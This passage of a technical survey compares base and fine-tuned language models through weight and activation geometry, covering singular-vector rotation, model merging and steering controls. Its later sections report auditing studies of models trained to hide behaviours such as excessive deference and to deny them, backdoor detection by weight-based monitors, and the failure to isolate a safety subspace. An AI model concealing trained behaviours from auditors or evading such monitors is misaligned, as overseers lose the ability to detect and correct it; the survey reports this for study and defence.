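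For each language $\ell$, they ran its words through both the multilingual model and the matching monolingual one. Let $Y_\ell$ and $Z_\ell$ be the two centred activation matrices. They computed $\Omega_\ell = Z_\ell^\top Y_\ell$, which records how the neurons of the two models vary together, and factorized all 33 of these matrices at once with a method called PARAFAC2:

$$\Omega_\ell \approx U_\ell\, \Sigma_\ell\, V^\top.$$

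The matrix $V$ belongs to the multilingual model and is the same for every language. Each monolingual model has its own $U_\ell$, so its neurons need not correspond to those of the other models. The diagonal matrix $\Sigma_\ell$ holds the strengths for that language, which Zhao and colleagues call the language's signature. The solution is unique if $U_\ell^\top U_\ell$ is the same for all languages, a result they credit to Richard Harshman's 1972 work.

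A signature value combines the strength in the multilingual model, the strength in the monolingual model and the correlation between them. For the same correlation, strengths of 2 and 6 give the same value as strengths of 3 and 4. Signals present in only one model drop out. In the example with the planted direction, $A^\top B$ equals the base model's Gram matrix and contains none of the new activity. PARAFAC2 can therefore show how strongly each language uses common axes, but it does not give a model-specific subspace as GSVD does.

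Zhao and colleagues averaged each signature into one number. This average fell from the lower to the upper layers, and the trend was statistically significant in 28 of the 33 languages. The languages differed least at layer 6, and Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that the middle layers represent different languages in a common subspace. They repeated the analysis for 17 grammatical categories, such as number, gender and tense, and most showed the same decline.

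Chinese and Japanese had lower averages than the other languages. To test whether their writing systems were responsible, Zhao and colleagues converted the texts of both into the Latin alphabet and retrained the models. The two languages then moved closer to the rest in every layer except the embedding layer. This experiment is better evidence than the correlation alone because it changed the suspected cause, but the conversion also discards distinctions that the original characters make.

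In another experiment, they cut a language's training data to a tenth, including the data for its monolingual model. The signatures of Korean, Turkish and Vietnamese fell from about 0.3 to almost zero, while those of English and French, which have close relatives among the 33 languages, barely changed. Help from related languages is a more likely explanation for this difference than weaker monolingual models, because the English and French monolingual models also had less data.

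The middle layers showed similar trends when they replaced their multilingual model with the public version of XLM-R, a widely used multilingual model, so the results did not depend entirely on their own small training run. Averages from the last layer also correlated with XLM-R's published scores across languages. The correlation was 0.66 for labelling parts of speech in 22 languages and 0.36 for a reasoning task in 12. It was highest, at 0.83, for a task with only four languages, too few to establish a relationship.

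Researchers could apply the same design to one base model and many fine-tuned versions of it, with $V$ as the base model's axes. A single $V$ need not fit dozens of fine-tuned models, so a poor fit would be evidence against the assumption that they share it. GSVD cannot provide this test for a single pair.

### What activations alone leave open

Chopra's differences at layer 22 are measured in the residual stream, so they include the effects of changes in all earlier layers. Quercia and colleagues' formula multiplies the same inputs by the old and new weights, which isolates the change in one layer but leaves out how changes in earlier layers altered that layer's inputs. Locating where a change arises requires both measurements.

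The inputs also limit what an analyst can find. Chopra used examples of the task the model was trained on, and Quercia and colleagues used data from before fine-tuning. A direction that is barely active on one kind of input may be active on the other, so an analyst using only one kind cannot tell whether fine-tuning changed a direction everywhere or only in the new task.

Overlap between two subspaces also needs a baseline. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) compares eight directions that carry answers in one language with eight that do so in another, and uses two controls: random subspaces of the same size, and subspaces from independently trained models. The overlap between a base model and its fine-tuned version can easily exceed both controls, because two random eight-dimensional subspaces of Gemma's 1,152-dimensional stream have an average squared cosine of 0.7 per cent,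 and independently trained models have unrelated coordinates. A stricter control, suggested earlier for GSVD axes, is the same parent model trained further on other data.

None of these measurements shows whether a direction affects the model's behavior. Chopra did shift activations along the directions of change, but then fed them into the autoencoder instead of the model's remaining layers. The experiment therefore shows which dictionary features respond to a shift, but not whether the model would have answered differently.

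## Evidence from weights on whether fine-tuning keeps the axes

Fine-tuning can change a model's activations only by changing its weights, and the weights, unlike activation measurements, do not depend on which inputs an analyst chooses. Comparing weights is therefore a separate way to check whether a base model and its fine-tuned version still use the same axes.

### What a rotated singular vector means

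A layer with weight matrix $W$ maps inputs $X$, one per row, to $XW$. In the SVD $W = U\Sigma V^\top$, the columns of $U$ are the layer's input directions, the columns of $V$ are its output directions, and each singular value is the gain from an input direction to the corresponding output direction.

Suppose fine-tuning rotated the residual stream, turning $X$ into $XR$, without changing the model's function. As in the earlier algebra, every matrix $W$ that reads from the stream would become $R^\top W$, with the same $R$. Its input directions would rotate with the stream, and its output directions would stay the same.

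Singular vectors can also turn when the activations hardly change. Take

$$W_{\text{base}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.01 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.99 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_{\text{tuned}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.01 & 0.01 \\ 0.01 & 0.99 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The singular vectors turn by 22.5 degrees on both sides, but no output moves by more than 1 per cent of the input's length. If the two input neurons are equally strong and uncorrelated, GSVD on the outputs gives strength ratios of about 1.02 and 0.98. The two gains were almost equal, so a tiny change turned the axes.

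The output's Gram matrix, $W^\top X^\top X W$, depends on the inputs $X$ as well as the weights $W$, so a direction with a large singular value carries little activity if the inputs rarely contain it.

### Uniform scaling and coordinated rotation

He and Cao (2026), in *Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models*, compared base models with two kinds of descendant: instruction-tuned models, and reasoning models trained on long worked solutions from a larger model. For each weight matrix, they divided the singular values after training by the base model's values at the same rank. These are the averages over the largest 90 per cent of the singular values:

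| Base model | Instruction-tuned, all matrices | Reasoning, most matrices | Reasoning, attention output matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.90–0.91 | 0.95–0.97 | 1.36 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.90–0.91 | 0.97–0.98 | 1.38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.00 | 0.99–1.00 | 1.41 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.40 |

The standard deviation around these averages is at most 0.02. As a control, He and Cao used Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has the same architecture as the first model but different pretraining data. Its averages were between 0.63 and 0.73, with standard deviations of up to 0.17.

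They interpret the scaling as a change of temperature, which controls how sharply a model concentrates its attention. Attention scores are products of queries and keys, so scaling the query and key matrices by about 0.91 each lowers the scores by about 18 per cent for the same inputs. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each training step, could also produce a uniform factor below 1.

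The factor near 1.4 matters more for GSVD. The attention output matrix and the last matrix of the feed-forward block both write into the residual stream. In the smallest reasoning model, their factors are 1.36 and 0.97 respectively, which multiply squared strengths by 1.84 and 0.94. Even without any rotation, directions written by attention would then have about twice the strength ratio of directions written by the feed-forward blocks, other things being equal. The reasoning models appear to come from one developer, DeepSeek, so this factor may be specific to its training recipe.

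For the singular vectors, He and Cao report that the two sides turn together:

$$U_{\text{post}} \approx U_{\text{base}}\,Q, \qquad V_{\text{post}} \approx V_{\text{base}}\,Q.$$

Here $Q$ mixes the base model's singular vectors and differs from matrix to matrix. A rotation of the neurons would multiply $U$ or $V$ from the left. The formula implies that the product $UV^\top$ stays almost the same, whereas a rotated stream would change it to $R^\top UV^\top$. So the coordinated rotations are evidence against a large rotation of the stream.

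He and Cao measure the agreement between the rotations on the two sides, $Q_1$ and $Q_2$, as $\|Q_1^\top Q_2 - I\|_F / n$. Two unrelated rotations of 1,500 dimensions would score only about $\sqrt{2/1500} \approx 0.037$, so a value near zero is weak evidence of agreement by itself. The useful evidence is that the fine-tuned models scored consistently lower than the separately pretrained control.

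Coordinated rotation may not need a special mechanism, because almost any small weight change produces it. Let $E$ be the change and $e_{ij} = u_i^\top E v_j$ its entries in terms of the base model's singular vectors. For a square matrix and to first order, vector $i$ mixes into vector $j$ by an amount $a$ on the left and $b$ on the right, where

$$\frac{a + b}{2} = \frac{e_{ij} + e_{ji}}{2(\sigma_j - \sigma_i)}, \qquad a - b = \frac{e_{ij} - e_{ji}}{\sigma_j + \sigma_i}.$$

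If two singular values are close, the left and right singular vectors rotate a lot on average, but the difference between their rotations stays small. If the values are far apart, neither side rotates much. He and Cao describe post-training as a perturbation of the pretrained weights. A stricter control would be to add random noise of the same size as the post-training change to the base model and check whether its left and right singular vectors also rotate together.

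They also edited the models by putting the base model's singular vectors back on one side of the attention matrices, which reduced accuracy to zero on all four benchmarks. Applying the other side's rotation to those vectors restored the smallest instruction-tuned model to 84.5 per cent on the school mathematics test GSM8K, compared with 85.1 originally. The same repair worked less well in the feed-forward blocks, where that model scored as low as 61.5 per cent and one edited 14-billion-parameter model stopped working.

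Another test replaced the fine-tuned models' singular values with uniformly scaled values from their base models. The smallest instruction-tuned model kept its GSM8K score but fell from 65.5 to 61.7 per cent on the harder MATH-500. The matching reasoning model rose from 62.9 to 69.5 per cent on GSM8K. That gain may come from the 1,024-token output limit, since the edited model wrote shorter solutions and probably reached the limit less often.

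### Leading singular vectors that barely move

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Induces a Reusable Spectral Basis for Downstream Task Adaptation*, emphasise stability instead. They studied 14 image models fine-tuned on ImageNet-1k and 18 language models, mostly relatives of BERT, fine-tuned on MultiNLI. They matched singular vectors by rank and measured the cosine between each vector before and after fine-tuning. The leading 30 stayed closely aligned. When they extended the comparison to the leading 200, similarity was lower for vectors further down the ranking. Similarity was also lower in deeper layers.

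Matching singular vectors by rank can exaggerate how much the weaker ones change. If two nearly equal singular values swap order, the matched vectors have a cosine of zero even though the pair still spans the same plane.

Yu and colleagues found that the axes were stable mainly because the updates were small. In some layers the update's largest singular value was about as large as that of the pretrained weights, but the leading singular vector stayed in place because the update was aligned with it.

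They also swapped leading singular vectors between versions of BERT while keeping the singular values fixed. Accuracy changed little when the new vectors came from the pretrained model or, in most cases, from a model fine-tuned on another task. Random vectors clearly reduced it. These results are consistent with the collapse in He and Cao's experiment, which replaced all the vectors on only one side and so broke the pairing between inputs and outputs, including among the many weaker vectors that had turned.

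| | He and Cao | Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main models | Text-generating language models, 1.5 to 14 billion parameters | Image models and mostly BERT-type language models |
| Comparison of singular vectors | Rotation on the left against rotation on the right, all ranks | Before against after, leading 30 to 200 |
| Leading vectors | Turn least | Stay closely aligned |
| Weaker vectors | Turn together on both sides | Less similar at lower ranks |
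| Singular values | Nearly uniform factors of 0.90 to 1.41 | Overall change mostly below 3 per cent, but up to 102 per cent in one image model |

The two studies agree on the singular vectors. The perturbation formula predicts both results if the leading singular values are well separated and the others are crowded together. The studies disagree on whether fine-tuning generally scales the singular values uniformly. In one matrix of ConvNeXt-Base, an image model pretrained with captions, the largest singular value grew by 84 per cent, while the weakest tenth grew by 636 per cent on average. The pattern that He and Cao call a fundamental law for language models does not hold for all fine-tuning.

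Yu and colleagues argue that the leading singular vectors are stable because they are useful. As evidence, they report that an image model's singular vectors changed much faster when they fine-tuned it on randomly shuffled labels than on the true labels. But memorising random labels may require larger weight changes, which would rotate the vectors whether or not they were useful.

Another experiment fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3 by adjusting only a 300-by-300 matrix of coefficients between leading singular vectors in the last two blocks. This used 0.2 per cent of the parameters and averaged 86.7 on the GLUE language benchmark, against 88.3 for full fine-tuning. The method keeps the subspace but not the individual axes, because the off-diagonal coefficients can rotate singular vectors within it. Using middle or trailing vectors instead made only a modest difference, which weakens the case that the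 leading axes are especially suited to new tasks.

This evidence supports shared axes among the strongest activation directions. It is too coarse to show whether the weak directions also share axes, because there a one-degree rotation can produce a strength ratio of 4.8, as the earlier example showed.

### Angles between training methods

*Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues, 2026) examines whether different fine-tuning methods change the same model in the same directions. It compares six methods of training Qwen3-4B-Instruct on mathematics. All six used LoRA on the attention matrices and drew on the same set of solutions, written by a larger model.

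Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate every solution, while RFT uses only the correct ones. RIFT weights each solution by its reward, and offline GRPO weights it by its reward relative to other solutions to the same problem. DFT multiplies the loss on each token by the probability the model assigns to that token. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of a preferred and a rejected solution.

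Nikolich and colleagues took the ten strongest output directions of each weight update and computed their principal angles against SFT. The table gives medians over 144 weight matrices.

| Method compared with SFT | Smallest angle | Largest of ten angles |
|---|---|---|
| RFT | 6.7° | 36° |
| RIFT | 8.2° | 40° |
| Offline GRPO | 18.5° | 76° |
| DFT | 26.7° | 85° |
| DPO | 54.6° | 90° |

DPO is the clear outlier at 54.6 degrees, but that angle is still smaller than expected by chance. The smallest angle between two random ten-dimensional subspaces of a 1,000-dimensional space is about 80 degrees, and it is larger in wider layers.

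The preference loss may not fully explain DPO's large angle. DPO also used a tenth of the other methods' learning rate and trained on about 1,800 pairs, compared with about 75,000 examples for the others. In a separate SFT test, a tenfold change in learning rate alone lowered the cosine between two updates to about 0.55.

The angles are also small partly because all six methods started from the same random LoRA matrices. When Nikolich and colleagues repeated the same method from a different random start, the cosine between the two updates was only 0.07 to 0.36, depending on the learning rate. The strongest output direction still agreed at 0.99, but the strongest input direction agreed at only 0.07 at the lowest learning rate. This difference arises because LoRA writes the update as a product of two matrices, and the random one determines which inputs the update responds to early in training.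 An analyst who compares only input directions could therefore mistake the effect of a different random start for that of a different training method.

They also compared hidden states on 100 problems using CKA. The similarity between SFT and RIFT stayed above 0.99 in every layer, while DPO's similarity to offline GRPO and DFT fell to about 0.45 in the late layers. DPO's update was about one-thirteenth the size of SFT's, and it preserved the starting model's accuracy on GSM8K, while the imitation methods lowered it by about six points. The low CKA may therefore reflect how far the other methods moved the model.

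All these angles are between updates, and each update is small compared with the weights it changes. Two fine-tuned models can therefore keep nearly all the axes of their common parent even when their updates are perpendicular.

### Higher-order GSVD for more than two matrices

Comparing many fine-tuned models pair by pair gives a different set of axes for each pair. Higher-order GSVD instead gives $K$ matrices one common right factor $V$:

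$$A_i = U_i\,\Sigma_i\,V^\top, \qquad i = 1, \dots, K.$$

Skorobogat, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *Subspace-Boosted Model Merging*, apply it to weight differences, so $A_i$ is the change that fine-tuning on task $i$ made to one weight matrix. (An SVD of a single weight difference can also help an auditor find what a model has learned, as a later section explains.)

The calculation starts from the Gram matrices $D_i = A_i^\top A_i$ and averages their quotients over all pairs, in both orders:

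$$S = \frac{1}{K(K-1)} \sum_{i<j} \left(D_i D_j^{-1} + D_j D_i^{-1}\right).$$

The eigenvectors of $S$ are the columns of $V$. The strengths of model $i$ are the lengths of the columns of $A_i V^{-\top}$, and dividing each column by its length gives $U_i$. Weight differences often lack full rank, so Skorobogat and colleagues first add 0.01 times the sum of all the Gram matrices to each $D_i$.

With two matrices, this normally gives the same axes as GSVD. But an axis with strength ratio $\rho$ has eigenvalue $(\rho + 1/\rho)/2$, which is the same for $\rho$ and $1/\rho$. In the rotated layer with ratios of 4 and 1/4, $S$ is 2.125 times the identity, so every direction is an eigenvector and the method does not determine the axes.

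With three or more matrices, one set of axes normally can't diagonalize all the Gram matrices, as the earlier count of adjustable numbers showed. Higher-order GSVD still reproduces each $A_i$, but the columns of $U_i$ are generally no longer perpendicular, so the strengths leave out part of each model's structure.

Decomposing three models together can miss the directions that fine-tuning changed. This happens in the planted example if we include a third model whose fine-tuning adds the same amount of activity along $(1, -1)$ instead of $(1, 1)$. GSVD between the base model and either fine-tuned model recovers the planted direction. For all three together, $S$ is approximately $\mathrm{diag}(1.51, 2.11)$, so the common axes are neuron 1 and neuron 2. Both fine-tuned models have squared strengths of 7 and 4 on these axes. They differ only in the columns of $U_i$, whose dot product is 0.57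 in one model and −0.57 in the other.

### Merging models by common and unique directions

Model merging combines several fine-tuned versions of a base model without further training. The simplest method, task arithmetic, adds up their weight differences, scales the sum and adds it to the base weights.

Skorobogat and colleagues found that merging concentrates the result in few directions. They measured this with the stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. In one layer of a vision transformer, the stable rank was about 25 for single tasks but below 5 after merging 14 tasks.

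The proposed remedy, Subspace Boosting, takes an SVD of the merged difference and raises all singular values below a cut-off to the value at the cut-off. Used with task arithmetic on the vision transformer ViT-B/16, it raised average accuracy from 74.6 to 87.7 per cent for 8 tasks and from 65.7 to 71.6 per cent for 20.

These gains come from ordinary SVD. The paper uses higher-order GSVD to compare fine-tuned models and choose which to merge. For each pair, Skorobogat and colleagues average $|\log(\sigma_{i,k}/\sigma_{j,k})|$ over the common axes. They prefer pairs with high averages because these models use different directions and should interfere less. The two fine-tuned models in the planted example would score zero even though their changes point in different directions.

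Wang, Zou and Li (2026), in *Separating Common and Unique Directions for Model Merging*, use shared axes in the merge itself. Their method, Common–Unique Subspace Decomposition (CUSD), works on each weight matrix separately:

1. Compute shared axes $v_k$ from the weight differences $A_i$.
2. Measure each task's strength $\|A_i v_k\|$ on every axis and take the standard deviation across tasks.
3. Find a valley in the distribution of these deviations. Axes below it count as common, and the rest count as unique.
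4. Project each $A_i$ onto the common axes to get $C_i$, and call the remainder $R_i$.
5. Merge the common parts with an existing method $\mathcal{F}$ and add the remainders with their own weight $\beta$, giving $\mathcal{F}(C_1, \dots, C_K) + \beta \sum_i R_i$.

CUSD only approximates a higher-order GSVD, because it regularizes and symmetrizes the averaged quotients to make the axes perpendicular. Step 4 requires perpendicular axes to split each $A_i$ cleanly. The exact axes usually aren't perpendicular, as with $(1, 1)$ and $(4, -1)$ in the two-model planted example. "Unique" here loosely describes an axis that one or a few tasks dominate, though other tasks may also use it.

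Wang and colleagues tested CUSD on 11 base models with four merging methods each. They scored each merged model on a scale where the separate fine-tuned models count as 100. CUSD raised the score for 42 of the 44 combinations, left one unchanged and lowered one by 0.3 points. With task arithmetic, the image model ViT-B/32 rose from 71.8 to 85.0. The largest gain was 22.5 points, on the text model RoBERTa-Large, while no generative language model gained more than 4.3.

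This is good evidence that treating the two groups of directions differently helps merging, but weaker evidence that the axes are the right ones. CUSD has a coefficient, $\beta$, that the plain methods lack, so some of the gain may come from keeping strong directions at a larger scale. Comparing these axes with random perpendicular ones, or with those from an ordinary SVD of all the weight differences together, would separate the two effects.

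*Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (Damirchi, Abbasnejad and colleagues, 2025) splits weight differences by projecting onto the column space of one difference and then of another, instead of using GSVD. The eigenvalues of the combined projection are the squared cosines of the principal angles. Directions with eigenvalues above 0.85 count as shared, which for two tasks means an angle below about 23 degrees. The method ignores the size of the weight change along each direction, so a direction with a large change for one task and a very small change for another can count as shared. It also needs low-rank or truncated differences, because the column space of a full-rank square matrix includes every direction. Giving the shared parts their own coefficients raised average accuracy from 69.0 to 73.6 per cent in an eight-task merge.

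### The claim of a universal weight subspace

Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis*, make the much broader claim that networks with the same architecture converge to a common low-dimensional subspace in each layer, largely regardless of their starting weights, data and task. Their evidence comes from over 1,200 models, including about 500 LoRA updates to Mistral-7B, 500 vision transformers and 50 Llama 3 8B models. They stack the weights of many models, subtract a mean, and find that a few principal directions explain most of the remaining variance.

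Many of these models were fine-tuned from the same pretrained network, so the directions they share do not show that unrelated networks would converge to them. All the Mistral updates modify one pretrained network. Kaushik and colleagues describe the Llama models as having different initialisations, but these almost certainly started from Meta's public model, because pretraining 50 such models from scratch would be extremely expensive.

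Subtracting the mean only partly answers the objection. Subtracting the average weight matrix removes the parent's weights and leaves only the differences between its descendants. But when the method decomposes just one side of a weight matrix, it subtracts only one average number per row or column on that side. For lightly fine-tuned models, most of the parent's matrix then remains in every copy, and the principal directions are largely the parent's. Even subtracting the full average matrix leaves similarities among the descendants, since Yu and colleagues found updates that followed the parent's leading directions.

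Kaushik and colleagues acknowledge part of this. Their theory matches weights to functions only in an idealised case, where all models start from the same pretrained weights and stay close enough to them for a linear approximation. They say the theory motivates the method but does not prove universality.

Their experiments with networks trained from scratch, including ResNet-50 image classifiers, are therefore the more relevant test. Independently trained networks have unrelated hidden-neuron numberings, as Zhu and colleagues found, so a subspace common to them would be surprising. Shuffling each network's hidden neurons, while adjusting the neighbouring weights to preserve its function, would be a useful control. If the common subspace remained, it could not depend on particular neurons having the same role in every network.

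## Whether changing the recovered directions changes behaviour

A direction can carry information about what a model is processing without affecting what the model does. *Knocked Off Course* (2026) reports an example from models that control robots. A linear probe could detect from the activations that something had rotated the robot. In one set of results, however, changing only the probe's direction shifted the robot's turn by 0.002, no more than changing random directions did. Changing everything in the activation vector except that direction shifted the turn by 0.237.

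Like the probe, strength ratios and principal angles can't show whether behaviour depends on a direction. To learn that, an experimenter has to change the direction while the model is running.

### Adding, removing and replacing a direction

For one input, let $h$ be the fine-tuned model's activation vector and $h_0$ the base model's. Let $x$ be the pattern of a component and $w$ its filter, scaled so that $w^\top x = 1$. The main operations are:

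| Operation | New activation vector |
|---|---|
| Add the component | $h + \alpha x$ |
| Remove it | $h - (w^\top h)\,x$ |
| Replace it with the base model's value | $h - (w^\top h)\,x + (w^\top h_0)\,x$ |
| Keep only this part of what fine-tuning changed | $h_0 + (w^\top (h - h_0))\,x$ |

Most experiments use one vector as both pattern and filter, setting $w = x / \|x\|^2$. Removing a component this way can alter other components. In the worked GSVD example, the planted pattern was $(1, 1)$ and the unchanged one was $(4, -1)$. Removing the planted component with its GSVD filter does not alter $(4, -1)$, but an ordinary projection turns it into $(2.5, -2.5)$. If behaviour then changed, the experimenter could not tell which component was responsible.

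A direction is sufficient for a behaviour if adding it produces the behaviour in a model that otherwise lacks it. It is necessary if removing it stops the behaviour. Neither property implies the other. Suppose a model refuses a request whenever either of two directions is active. Adding either one causes refusals, so each is sufficient, but when both are active, the model still refuses if only one is removed. Conversely, removing a direction that the model needs for writing grammatical sentences would also stop it from refusing properly, although that direction is not specific to refusal.

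*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) applies both tests to an unwanted response mode called derailing. Adding the direction produced the behaviour. The removal test removed the direction at all 80 layers, because later layers could otherwise add it back. In two runs of 50 completions each, the number that derailed fell from 21 to 9 and from 23 to 5. Removing a random direction instead left 19 and 23. The direction therefore accounts for most of the behaviour, but some derailing does not depend on it.

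### Random directions as a control

The random removal in that experiment still changed the text of 42 and 44 of the 50 completions, so it was strong enough to affect the model, but it did not affect the behaviour. In other cases, a random direction can change the behaviour too. In a steering experiment on the language model OLMo, *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) found that a random direction lowered the share of outputs in the target category by 6.6 percentage points, and by 7.8 points at twice the strength. The chosen direction had a much larger effect, but an experimenter who tries only one random direction cannot know how typical its effect is.

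Equal length is also a weak standard, because two vectors of the same length can disturb a model by different amounts. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) therefore adds two stricter controls. One is calculated like the real steering vector, from the same examples but with shuffled labels. The other uses vectors that change the model's output on unrelated prompts as much as the real one does. Across 109 settings, the real vectors had a mean effect of 0.124 in the intended direction, while the effects of all the controls stayed near zero. This shows that the effect depends on which direction is chosen, but other directions might produce it too.

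For removal, a fair control would be matched on activity, using a direction that carries a similar amount but is unrelated to the behaviour. A random direction in a stream of 5,120 dimensions carries on average only 0.02 per cent of the squared activity, so removing it hardly changes anything, whereas a direction from GSVD or SVD may carry several per cent.

### Mean differences after narrow fine-tuning

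The simplest direction that separates a fine-tuned model from its parent is the difference between their mean activations. Centring the activations before GSVD removes this difference. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) found that it can reveal what the fine-tuning was about, even when the activations come from unrelated text.

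Their Activation Difference Lens runs both models on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text. For each of the first five tokens, it averages the difference between the two models' activations at the middle layer. To interpret each average, $\bar\delta$, the researchers insert it into a short prompt that leads the model to name the tokens the vector resembles. They also add it to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model answers everyday requests.

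The researchers tested 33 fine-tuned models with known training goals. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six had trained on bad advice that also made them misbehave more broadly, six had learned to hide a secret word, and one had developed a preference for cats from training on sequences of numbers. Depending on the type of training and the model, 20 to 80 per cent of the top tokens were relevant to the training topic. When the researchers steered the model that preferred cats with $\bar\delta$, it responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist with a sentence about a "cozy cat coffee".

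To measure how useful this information was, they gave it to an auditing agent based on GPT-5, which had to work out the purpose of the fine-tuning. Another language model graded the agent's answers from 1 to 5, where 2 roughly means it found the general topic.

| Agent | Models with grade 2 or higher | Models with grade 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|
| With the lens, no questions to the models | 82% | 24% |
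| With the lens, 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| Without the lens, 50 questions | 39% | 1% |

The gain came mostly from learning the topic. Seeing more examples does not explain it, because the agent without the lens had access to ordinary answers to the same prompts that the researchers used for steering. Even with the lens, the agent usually missed the finer details.

The steering experiment adds $\bar\delta$ to a model that already has the trained behaviour, so it only partly tests sufficiency. It shows that adding more of the direction brings out more of the training content. Adding the direction to the original model would be a stricter test.

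The team came closer to testing necessity by replacing the fine-tuned model's activity along $\bar\delta$ with the original model's. On the fine-tuning data, this made all three models worse at predicting the next token, so the direction was useful there. On ordinary text, it made the Qwen and Llama models better at predicting the next token. The researchers conclude that the shift is a form of overfitting. Every training example shares a topic, so the model can do better by representing that topic all the time. As a control, they replaced activity along the differences between pairs of real activation vectors, which are more likely than random vectors to lie in directions that the model uses. This had little effect except in the Gemma model, where replacing almost any direction was disruptive.

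The main objection to relying on this evidence is that narrow fine-tuning may leave unusually plain traces, so a method that succeeds here could fail on ordinary post-training. The team's own results support this objection. Broad chat training left little or no readable trace, and training on a specialised but more varied subject left a weaker trace than narrow fine-tuning did. Mixing ordinary text into the narrow data also weakened the trace, even when ordinary text made up only one part in eleven. When it made up half the data, none of the agents achieved an average grade above 2. Some models, most noticeably Llama, also learned the false facts less well from the mixed data, so part of the reduction may reflect weaker training.

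### Rank-one weight differences

An auditor can also keep only one direction of each weight difference and see whether the behaviour survives. Naphade, Ramanathan and colleagues did this in *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (2026), using AuditBench, a collection of 56 language models for testing auditing methods. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, who built the collection in *AuditBench* (2026), trained each model to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as excessive deference to users, and then trained it not to admit to the behaviour. Some models learned their behaviour from synthetic documents describing it, and others from transcripts demonstrating it.

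All 56 models are LoRA adapters, so each weight difference already has low rank. The auditing method takes the SVD of each difference, keeps only the largest component, and adds it to the base weights. It then asks the reduced model 15 general questions about unusual habits. An investigating agent reads the answers and proposes ten possible behaviours, and the audit succeeds if one of them is correct. The success rate was 85 to 98 per cent for models trained on synthetic documents, but only 18 to 38 per cent for those trained on transcripts, which is close to what other methods achieve.

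The method is based on the idea that the largest component holds the hidden behaviour and the smaller ones hold the training against admitting it. Many of the weight differences have a stable rank between 1 and 2, meaning that one singular value dominates, but this does not show that the two kinds of training are in separate components. Suppose the weight change for the hidden behaviour maps one input direction to a unit vector $u_1$, and the change for the training against admitting it maps a perpendicular input direction to a unit vector $u_2$, at 60 degrees to $u_1$. The squared singular values of the combined change are 1.5 and 0.5, so its stable rank is 1.33. Yet the largest component mixes the two changes equally, and on its own it maps both inputs to $(u_1 + u_2)/2$.

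The gap between 85–98 and 18–38 per cent has at least two possible explanations. One is that the transcript-trained adapters have higher stable ranks, so a single component leaves out more of the change. The other is that the rank-one model could still have the hidden behaviour but fail to report it when questioned. Documents that describe a behaviour may teach a model to talk about it, whereas transcripts may teach only the behaviour. Before any training against confession, the document-trained models admitted their behaviour 59 per cent of the time and the transcript-trained ones only 10.5 per cent.

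The direct way to separate these explanations is to test whether the model shows the behaviour, instead of asking the model about it. A second test would remove the largest component and keep the rest, which should eliminate the behaviour if the hypothesis is right. A third would shrink the whole weight difference to the size of its largest component, to check whether weakening the adapter is enough to undo the training against confession.

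Even if the geometric explanation is right, one component is not enough for every model. In a small follow-up on a model with 52 trained biases, the agent identified none from one component and three from two or three components. A fixed rank suits a model with one planted behaviour, but an auditor of a real model would not know how many behaviours there are. Naphade and colleagues also matched the rank-one result with a method that uses only the two models' output probabilities, so good auditing performance is not strong evidence that the recovered weight direction is the mechanism behind the behaviour.

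### Monitoring with singular vectors

The top singular vectors of a weight difference can also be used to detect unusual inputs. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) compute the weight difference for each matrix that writes into the residual stream and take the top singular vectors on its output side. While the model runs, they measure the cosine between each vector and the activations, and they flag any input that produces a cosine outside the range seen so far. The method needs neither the fine-tuning data nor examples of the behaviour.

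They tested it on a simulated stream of ordinary conversations with occasional uses of a planted backdoor. Across 13 models with backdoors, it caught 44 to 100 per cent of first uses, including every first use in nine models, and flagged about 1 per cent of normal inputs. In three models trained to suppress particular knowledge (unlearning), it recognised 36 to 95 per cent of inputs about the suppressed content, with false alarms on about 2 per cent.

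A false-alarm rate of 1 per cent is still a burden when misuse is rare. If one request in 10,000 used the backdoor, there would be about 100 false alarms for each request that used it. Monitoring is also a weaker test of a direction than the causal tests are, because the direction only has to respond to the trigger and need not contribute to the behaviour.

The directions can also reveal unplanned effects of training. Several directions in OLMo responded to marketing text and to prompts for the image generator Midjourney, and the researchers found similar material in a dataset used to fine-tune OLMo.

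### The search for a separable safety subspace

If safe behaviour had its own subspace, developers could protect that subspace during later fine-tuning. In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025, presented at ICLR 2026), Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues looked for such a subspace in five Llama and Qwen models. Their candidates were the leading singular directions of two weight updates, one that turned a base model into its public aligned version and one from training specifically on safe answers.

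In the first experiment, the researchers fine-tuned the models separately on mathematics and on harmful answers, then kept only the part of each new update that lay inside a candidate subspace. This subspace retained no more of the update's squared norm than a random subspace of equal rank, but it preserved more of both the gain in mathematics and the harm. The candidate directions therefore influenced behaviour but were not specific to safety.

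The second experiment used training data that was 80 per cent mathematics and 20 per cent harmful answers. Removing the candidate subspace from the update reduced both harm and mathematical ability. For the Qwen model with three billion parameters, the full update raised accuracy from 0.61 to 0.73 and the harm score, on a scale from 1 to 5, from 1.47 to 1.99. At the setting that split the directions in half, accuracy was 0.65 and the harm score was 1.69, so the model kept about a third of the accuracy gain and two fifths of the added harm.

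The third experiment compared the leading subspaces of the updates directly. If $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ have perpendicular unit columns that span two subspaces of $k_1$ and $k_2$ dimensions, the overlap is

$$\frac{\|Q_1^\top Q_2\|_F^2}{\min(k_1, k_2)},$$

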